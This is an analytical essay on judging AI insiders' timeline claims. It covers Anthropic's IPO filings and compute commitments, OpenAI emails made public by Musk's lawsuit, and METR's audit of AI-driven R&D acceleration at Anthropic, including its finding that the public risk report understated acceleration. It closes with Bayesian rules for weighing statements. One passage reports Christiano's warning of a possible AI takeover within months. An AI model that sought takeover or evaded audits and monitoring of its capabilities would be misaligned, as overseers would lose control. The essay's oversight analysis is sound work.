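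Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times as high as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Almost any company growing that fast should expect to slow down, whatever it believes about AGI. So although Anthropic's statement that it expects its revenue growth rate "to decline over time" seems at odds with a country of geniuses in a datacenter being a year or so away, it doesn't necessarily contradict the essays.

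### What Anthropic's spending implies

When Anthropic first filed, its computing commitments were roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count and as much as $750 billion by Kahn's. In the November amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

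The revenue Anthropic needs to meet these commitments depends on when the payments fall due. Rijo describes them as running over the next two decades. If Anthropic can spend half of its revenue on them, equal payments over 20 years would come to about $45 billion a year and require $90 billion of annual revenue, about 1.3 times the third-quarter rate. If most of the money fell due within five years, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $358 billion, or 5.3 times that rate.

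Even the second figure does not require AGI. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and four or five more quarters of growth at that rate would be enough. The commitments show that its leaders expect demand for AI to keep rising steeply, but someone who expected AI to remain a very good assistant to programmers and accountants for 20 years might sign the same contracts.

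How a lab divides its computing power is more informative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. A company that thought its models were close to their limit would have little reason to spend four times as much on developing new models as on running its current ones. But a company that expected only moderate improvements might also do so if it knew that customers would leave for a rival with a slightly better model.

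Anthropic also used $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Together with $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic evidently wanted more computing power than it had planned for. If its leaders had inflated their internal forecasts as much as critics say they inflate their public ones, the company should have had capacity to spare.

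Several things weaken the inference from spending to belief. The first is other people's money. Suppose a founder is considering a $50 billion data center that will bring a net gain of $60 billion if AI advances quickly and will be worthless if it does not. If p is the probability of quick progress, a founder paying for all of it breaks even when:

60p = 50(1 − p), so p = 50/110, or about 45 percent

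If lenders put up $40 billion and cannot recover it from the founder, the founder stands to lose only $10 billion. Ignoring interest:

60p = 10(1 − p), so p = 10/70, or about 14 percent

The building looks the same from outside, but in the second case it proves much less about what the founder believes.

Anthropic gets much of its money from its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes under which Broadcom, a chip company, covers Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent interest, which compounds instead of coming due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. That is expensive for a company that doubts its own growth, though Broadcom would bear much of the loss if the growth never came. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue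 targets, which suggests it wants more than Anthropic's word about its prospects.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm, listed Google and Amazon as Anthropic's largest equity investors. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for cloud services. An investor with no such sales would have more reason to ask whether the spending made sense.

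Contract terms also matter. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver, so construction delays would postpone the bills, and the suppliers may prefer renegotiating with a struggling customer to bankrupting it. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, a little over 1 percent of what it has since promised to spend. Anthropic's leaders are relying on demand that customers have not yet committed to, which is some evidence that they believe it will come.

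Fear of falling behind can justify the spending too. A lab leader who gives early AGI only a 10 percent chance may still buy as much computing power as rivals do, because a lab without it would not survive if AGI did come early. Competition can also make a sincere believer look hesitant. In his 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for a boom that came just a year later than it expected. A founder who expects powerful AI in two years but is unsure how quickly customers will pay for it should spend less than the forecast alone would justify, so moderate spending doesn't show that the forecast is insincere.

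Insiders' sales of their own shares are an imperfect test of what they believe. Existing shareholders planned to sell about 23.6 million of the 825 million shares in Anthropic's offering, or less than 3 percent. The rest were new shares, sold to raise money for the company. This doesn't suggest that shareholders were rushing to sell, but agreements with underwriters normally restrict such sales. People also sell shares for personal reasons, such as buying a house, as well as because they have lost confidence in the company.

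### Private papers that a lawsuit made public

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, made public emails that their writers had not expected outsiders to see. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, sent Musk a memo on the business of building AGI. He thought that within three years AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. In as little as four years, he wrote, a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm might take another two to four years, which put his earliest dates for AGI between 2023 and 2025.

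OpenAI was much vaguer in public. In its April 2018 charter, it said only that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". Sutskever went a little further in a talk that autumn, saying that people should take near-term AGI seriously as a possibility, but he did not repeat the dates. The public and private statements are compatible, since a person can have an early date in mind and be very unsure of it. Still, anyone who assumed that OpenAI always exaggerated in public would have wrongly expected its private forecasts to be more cautious.

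The memo is also an imperfect record of what Sutskever believed. Musk was OpenAI's most important donor, and the memo was part of a discussion about how to raise far more money. Sutskever had the same reason to give Musk early dates that any founder has with an investor. In public he had reason to be careful, because in 2017 many AI researchers still thought talk of imminent AGI was foolish.

The two nearer predictions in the memo can now be scored. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest in September 2025, 98 months after the memo predicted it would take 36. That is a delay ratio of about 2.7, or a little more if "consistently" requires further wins. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem a year later, so the ratio for the theorem prediction is at most about 3. It could be lower, because AI may have proved a qualifying theorem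 earlier. These are only two predictions by one person, but few three-year forecasts by insiders have reached their deadlines. Both ratios are at the high end of Todd's range for six-month forecasts, which is some reason to expect longer forecasts to slip by a larger factor.

Musk's emails show that private remarks can be candid without being useful forecasts. When he left OpenAI's board in February 2018, OpenAI said this would prevent a future conflict of interest with Tesla. In private, he was telling its leaders that they were losing to Google, and that December he put their chance of staying relevant at "0%" unless they changed dramatically and found far more money. OpenAI found more money, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, so the forecast went untested. But the emails do show that the public explanation for his departure left out a lot.

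Lawyers chose which of these papers to attach. Musk's side picked emails that embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI published others that embarrassed Musk, so nobody should treat the collection as a fair sample of what either side thought. Executives have also learned from cases like this one, and probably write more carefully now. A diary is better still, since it has no audience, and the case brought out parts of one that Greg Brockman kept. The best-known entries, however, concern money and control of the company rather than dates. (Anthropic produces public and private versions of its risk report, which the next section takes up.)

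### People who left

The clearest costly signal from an AI insider is Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms when he left in 2024. He said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the terms and he kept the shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. Someone who only wanted attention could have signed, kept the money and talked about AI in general.

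Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he meant it when he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. It is weaker evidence for his mid-2024 forecast of about an even chance of AGI by 2027. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have had less reason to give up so much for the freedom to warn about it, but might have done so on principle. If AGI was near, the shares Kokotajlo was giving up might soon be worth several times as much, so his forecast made the sacrifice larger, unless he thought money would matter less after AGI.

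Kokotajlo now has other incentives. He runs the AI Futures Project, which depends on donors, and he is famous for the scenario "AI 2027". A later date makes that work seem less urgent. Yet when progress in 2025 fell behind the scenario, he publicly moved his median from 2028 to around 2030. Because that change went against his interest, it should raise a reader's trust in his dates more than his refusal does.

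Other former employees raise money. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund with the same name. The essay attracts clients to the fund. The fund also gives him a financial reason to forecast accurately, because it loses money if demand for AI disappoints. But a manager who invests other people's money earns fees in the meantime.

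Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months, before it had a product. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI that can learn as people do was about five to 20 years away. Over eight years, the earliest date he forecast had moved from 2023 to about 2030. The new range suits a company that needs investors to be patient and to believe that bigger versions of existing models will not be enough, just as LeCun's doubts suit his start-up. Sutskever could equally have changed his forecast because he learned from being wrong.

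Founding a company is weak evidence about the founder's timelines. A start-up usually needs five years or more to succeed, so a researcher who leaves a leading lab to build one is probably not certain that the lab will have AGI within two years. Researchers who expect AGI that soon have a strong reason to stay where it is being built, even if they are unhappy there. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start a rival more focused on safety, as Huamani recounts, and they now run a company with all of OpenAI's incentives.

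Campaigners depend on attention rather than sales. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, two months before its shares began trading, and his warning prompted a debate across the industry. Departing employees normally keep the shares they have already earned, so how much money he lost by leaving then depends on how many he had earned. A campaigner who later decides that the danger is further off has a reason not to say so, because it would disappoint followers.

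Former employees who speak out are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year. Ninety take other jobs and say nothing, some because of the speech limits described earlier, and ten publish warnings. Journalists will quote the ten, who may be right but are unlikely to have typical timelines. The most useful forecasts come from former employees with no stake in when AGI arrives. For example, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was then running an education start-up that did not obviously need AGI to come early or late.

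### Ranking the sources

The ranking below orders sources by how hard they are to fake, hardest first. The order is a judgment, and a source near the top can still provide little evidence about dates.

| Rank | Source | Why it is hard or easy to fake | What it shows about timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large personal sacrifice, such as Kokotajlo's refusal | The person expects to lose the money for good | Sincere concern, and only indirectly a date |
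| 2 | Statements of present fact in a share-offering document | The company is liable even for innocent mistakes | How much AI already does inside the lab |
| 3 | Cash spent at a premium, such as short-term computing contracts | The loss appears in the accounts within months | Demand over the next year |
| 4 | Private emails and diaries | The writer expected few readers, but may have been persuading one of them | Sometimes an actual date |
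| 5 | Long-term computing commitments | They bind the company, but other people carry much of the risk | Strong demand for years, with or without AGI |
| 6 | Forecasts by former employees with no related business or campaign | Lying gains them little, and so does careful thought | A date based on aging inside knowledge |
| 7 | Risk warnings in a share-offering document | Lawyers include them even when the risk is small | That the company does not rule the event out |
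| 8 | Forecasts by former employees who raise money or campaign | Their income or following depends on the message | A date that needs correcting for the new incentive |
| 9 | Essays, interviews and investor videos | The speaker gains at once and rarely pays for an error | The most explicit dates, and the most heavily shaded |

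## Checking insiders' reports of how fast their own research is moving

Many of the shortest timelines depend on the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research. Insiders can watch this happen, but most of what they have published is their own impressions, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

A modest error in those impressions can move a forecast by many months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to predict when AI would automate coding from how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading labs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, so that zero means no gain, and estimate how quickly the result doubles. They then extend the trend until it reaches the level of full automation.

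Suppose full automation is equivalent to making engineers 25 times as fast, and the speedup minus one doubles every six months. If engineers now work four times as fast, that quantity has to grow from 3 to 24, which takes 18 months. If they feel four times as fast but really work only twice as fast, it has to grow from 1 to 24, which takes more than 27 months.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

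METR tested such impressions in a randomized trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

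A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it and felt like 80. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. They had no product to promote, so this was an honest error. In March 2026, the median respondent among Anthropic's research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. If they overestimated by the same factor, they were really producing about 2.7 times as much. The factor is only a rough guide, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and the developers already knew their code unusually well.

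METR reported newer data in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Trials like these need people who will sometimes work without AI, and they may be hardest to find at an AI lab.

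Some researchers have tried to estimate the gain from what people produce. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and used standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone were plausibly making individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate avoids relying on anyone's sense of speed, but it assumes the code is useful. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In March, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the software fixes by AI agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

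### A staff survey that leaned the other way

Surveys can also make AI look weaker than it is. In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's tests of autonomous work had mostly become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey was too weak to support the argument.

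The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

The wording may have encouraged low answers too. The survey began with a statement to employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

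Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 people below 50 percent and one unknown. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

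METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating a field of research. It also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning: AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up research enormously without fully automating it.

No single correction works for every self-report, because the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, while Anthropic's questionnaire steered people toward underestimating what AI could do.

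### Anthropic's August report and METR's November estimate

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was asking how much AI was speeding up its research as well as whether AI could replace researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

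In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but "not yet" a doubling. According to SiliconANGLE, the company also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Meanwhile, METR examined the same question from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they also saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

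On November 5, METR published two reports, the main one being *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

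Most of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only possible errors in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

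The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement and favor the lower estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison could hide a real acceleration.

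Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier model's documentation.

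METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling, its own contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7:

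2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Starting from 1.4 instead gives about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which was nearly right by the lower estimate but far too low by the higher one.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could happen soon. The measured gains come from tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so they don't measure how much faster Anthropic is getting at messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

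Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

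### How people can feel 12 times faster when progress only doubles

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It seems to contradict an overall twofold acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not take part in the project, shows how both numbers could be right.

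Suppose capabilities improve at a rate a + c, where a comes from better algorithms and c from more training compute. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the new contribution from algorithms has to be:

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

Algorithmic progress has to become 3 times as fast if a and c were equal at first, and 2.5 times as fast if c was half of a.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, which makes algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experimental compute. With compute fixed, tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she estimates that AI would have to multiply labor by four to nine. She raises this to around ten because a lab that moves faster uses up its easy discoveries faster.

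The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. If labor accounted for only a third of algorithmic progress and experiments for the rest, tripling progress would take 27 times as much labor, and the staff's estimate would be far too low. The 2025 trial suggests that the poll's figure could also be too high by half or more.

The same calculation is more useful for discounting self-reports. If a and c are equal, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would double algorithmic progress and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. If we first divide the reported gain by 1.5, to allow for the error in METR's trial, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. So an executive's claim that staff are four times as productive gives little reason to think the lab's models are improving four times as fast.

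### Why the public and private versions of the August report differed

METR's other report on November 5 was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it could compare the public report with a private version.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version that it was below the threshold. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

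METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Rounding could account for some of this. Anthropic had set a threshold of two and reported that it had not reached it. That was literally consistent with its estimate, which was below two, but a reader who heard "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a figure like 1.4.

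Anthropic was also uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the true figure is below two can honestly write "not yet", and METR's own results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic did acknowledge in the public report that its confidence was declining. But uncertainty does not explain why it told readers of the private version that it might plausibly have passed two and gave the public a firmer answer. Commercial secrecy is not a good explanation either, because the private statement contains no method a rival could copy.

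Deliberate understatement would explain the difference, since a lab has reason to play down its progress when it reports on a safety threshold. But a company determined to hide its speed would have been unwise to show METR the private version. Amodei told the public in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", so Anthropic was hardly hiding the general direction.

Dated drafts would help separate these explanations. They could show whether the doubts were added to the private version after the public text was final, or whether someone removed them, and why. A longer series of reports would also help, because if Anthropic were only rounding, it would announce a result of 2.03 as readily as it had announced one of 1.97. In the November amendment to its S-1, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report, published four days later, as showing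 that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Another test would be to see whether Anthropic describes the same measurement differently to investors, who may welcome a higher number. Its investor video made bolder claims than the August report, but it came out after newer models had given the company more evidence. A fair comparison would need statements from about the same time.

For now, the difference is modest evidence of shading. Suppose a lab that shades its reports would leave out such a doubt 80 percent of the time, and a lab that only simplifies them would leave it out 40 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 30 percent suspicion of shading to about 46 percent. Whatever the cause, a lab that reports being below a threshold may be only just below it.

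### How outside forecasters changed their minds

METR's findings surprised the AI Futures Project, although it had long predicted rapid progress. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Even his model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

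Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect such an AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts. They estimate that the current acceleration puts the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

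Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. When they keep only the versions of their model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November, the median date for the AI researcher is February 2027. If they also assume a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moves later, because the first condition alone implied faster growth. Extrapolating staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, although the group warns that those reports may be too optimistic.

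Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, also became more worried. In a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called for a pause until alignment and security improve. Like Amodei's warning in September, his forecast concerns a danger, not the arrival of AGI. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

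In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until it produces superintelligence. Others tended to combine these two conclusions.

Progress will keep accelerating only if better models supply more research labor, that labor produces more research even with fixed computing power, and that research produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first step. A near doubling without a shortage of computing power also counts against the view that computing power is already a severe bottleneck, though a shortage could still appear later. Davidson's revised post makes the shift toward shorter timelines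 conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

Some people changed their views less. Mowshowitz made only minor adjustments, because the labs had already been saying much the same thing. He has a point, since outsiders who heavily discounted the labs' claims of acceleration would in this case have missed something that METR then found good reason to believe.

Mowshowitz also acknowledges that many people are skeptical. In one detailed challenge, *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways. Allowing for a one-time jump when Mythos appeared, dprkay found that later progress was 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the new trend ten weeks later raised this to 1.69. dprkay tentatively concluded that the pace had recently doubled but had been closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The apparent change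 might also be noise, since the error bars are large.

Naam found that AI performs far better on benchmarks than in the labs' own work, which gives skeptics another reason for caution. If that gap persists, doubling the pace of progress on benchmarks may speed up the full automation of research by less than the new forecasts imply.

These revisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be. Cotra and Lifland's group were both interpreting the same METR report, and METR began as a project at a research center that Christiano founded. A reader who has already taken METR's estimate into account should not adjust again just because each of them found it alarming, though their arguments about what happens next are new.

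### What makes an outside audit informative

The public can learn more from an audit than from an insider's statement if the auditor sees evidence the public cannot and is free to contradict the company. METR worked at Anthropic under several sets of terms in 2026. In October, for example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

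| METR's review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February risk report, reviewed in spring | Report, supplementary documents and written answers | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| August report's misalignment section, reviewed in October | Internal report | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, published in November | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

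METR had seen less in the first two reviews, so there was less to remove. Their clean record therefore does not make them more informative. In November, readers saw only part of the evidence but got the judgment of people who had seen much more.

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities midway through. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, so the check's absence isn't evidence either way. But if a company can stop an inquiry that has already begun, readers need to know which ones it stopped.

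The effect of redactions depends on what the auditor can say about them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, so Anthropic could not quietly leave in only the evidence it liked. But readers still could not test METR's reasoning. For instance, dprkay noticed that one Anthropic researcher's favored explanation for the acceleration was a factor other than AI, and the published report conceals what that factor was. METR knew what it was when it guessed 80 percent, but outside readers can't judge whether METR gave it enough weight.

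METR took no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it received free use of Anthropic's models and depends on labs' goodwill for future access. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect that access. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These pressures would tend to make METR gentler with Anthropic, so its finding that the public report had understated the acceleration is more credible.

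The choice of measure can matter as much as the auditor's independence. An honest auditor with full access could have reported 1.1 or 2.9 from the same index, depending on the assumptions. Choosing the main method before seeing the results would make it harder for either side to favor a convenient number. The measure must also stay hard enough to register progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly too easy for its models. Two weeks after the audit, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

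A second auditor could check METR's judgment without publishing Anthropic's secrets. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which could let officials read the unredacted report and say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

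## Combining insider statements into one probability

After examining a speaker's incentives, record and conduct, readers still need to turn the speaker's statement into a number. One method weighs the statement by how much more likely the speaker is to make it if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Another corrects the speaker's date for the usual delay.

This section estimates the chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, meaning that AI does all or nearly all of the work of developing better AI. The example assumes a reader who gives this a 30 percent chance before hearing from anyone at a lab. That figure and all other inputs without a named source are illustrative. Someone convinced by METR's November report on Anthropic might reasonably start at 60 percent.

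### Weighing one statement

An executive whose lab is raising money predicts that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Before hearing this, the reader put the chance at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The reader thinks the executive would make this prediction 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds by 1.5 gives new odds of about 0.64, which is a probability of 39 percent.

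Silence from this executive would have told the reader more. Its ratio is 10 to 40, or 0.25, which would cut the probability from 30 percent to about 10. (That assumes no lawyer has told the executive to keep quiet before a share sale.)

Now suppose an executive at a lab fighting a bill on automated research admits to lawmakers that the lab expects to automate its own research by the end of 2028. This is a statement against interest. The reader thinks the executive would admit it 50 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 5, which raises the probability from 30 percent to 68 percent. Only this ratio affects the result, so it doesn't matter that this executive is less likely to speak up than the first.

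| Chance of the statement if the event is coming | If it is not | Ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 11% | 31% | 61% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 39% | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 56% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% | 46% | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% | 68% | 88% |

The second column deserves the most effort. If the first executive were certain to speak when the event was coming, the answer would rise only from 39 percent to 42 percent, but if the executive made half as many false predictions, it would rise to 56 percent. A scored record of past forecasts is the best guide to how often someone predicts things that do not happen.

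Some insiders give a probability, which is harder to use than it looks. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. A commenter on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) describes a simple rule for multiplying one's own odds by the other person's. A 60 percent chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a reader who starts at 30 percent would again move to 39 percent.

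Under this rule, however, an insider who said 40 percent would lower a reader's estimate from 30 percent to 22, even though the insider's own estimate is higher. That makes sense only if the insider started from even odds and used evidence the reader lacked. But Clark based his forecast mainly on published papers, benchmark results and released products. A reader whose 30 percent already takes these into account has learned how a well-informed person interprets them, and that interpretation deserves less weight than news of an unpublished experiment.

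### When colleagues agree

Suppose five people at the same lab make the prediction, each with a ratio of 1.5. If their statements were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios to get 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise the probability to 76 percent, higher than the admission to lawmakers did. But the five have probably read the same internal memos and listened to the same chief executive, so their statements are unlikely to be independent.

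In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A colleague who agrees with the boss 80 percent of the time, whether or not the boss is right, adds nothing. If the colleague agrees 80 percent of the time when the boss is right and 60 percent when the boss is wrong, agreement has a ratio of 80 to 60, or 1.33, and raises the reader's probability from 39 percent to 46. Disagreement has a ratio of 20 to 40, or 0.5, and lowers the probability from 39 percent to 24, so one dissenter can more than cancel the effect of the boss's prediction.

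Readers seldom know enough to estimate those chances for every colleague. A shortcut is to estimate how many independent statements the group is worth. If n people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group counts as:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent estimates, each with error variance σ², has an error variance of σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies this kind of equivalence.

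With a correlation of 0.8, the five colleagues count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2 statements. The combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.2, or about 1.6, which gives a probability of 41 percent, only two percentage points higher than after one executive's statement. Adding more colleagues who agree would change little, since at this correlation even a thousand count as less than 1.25 statements.

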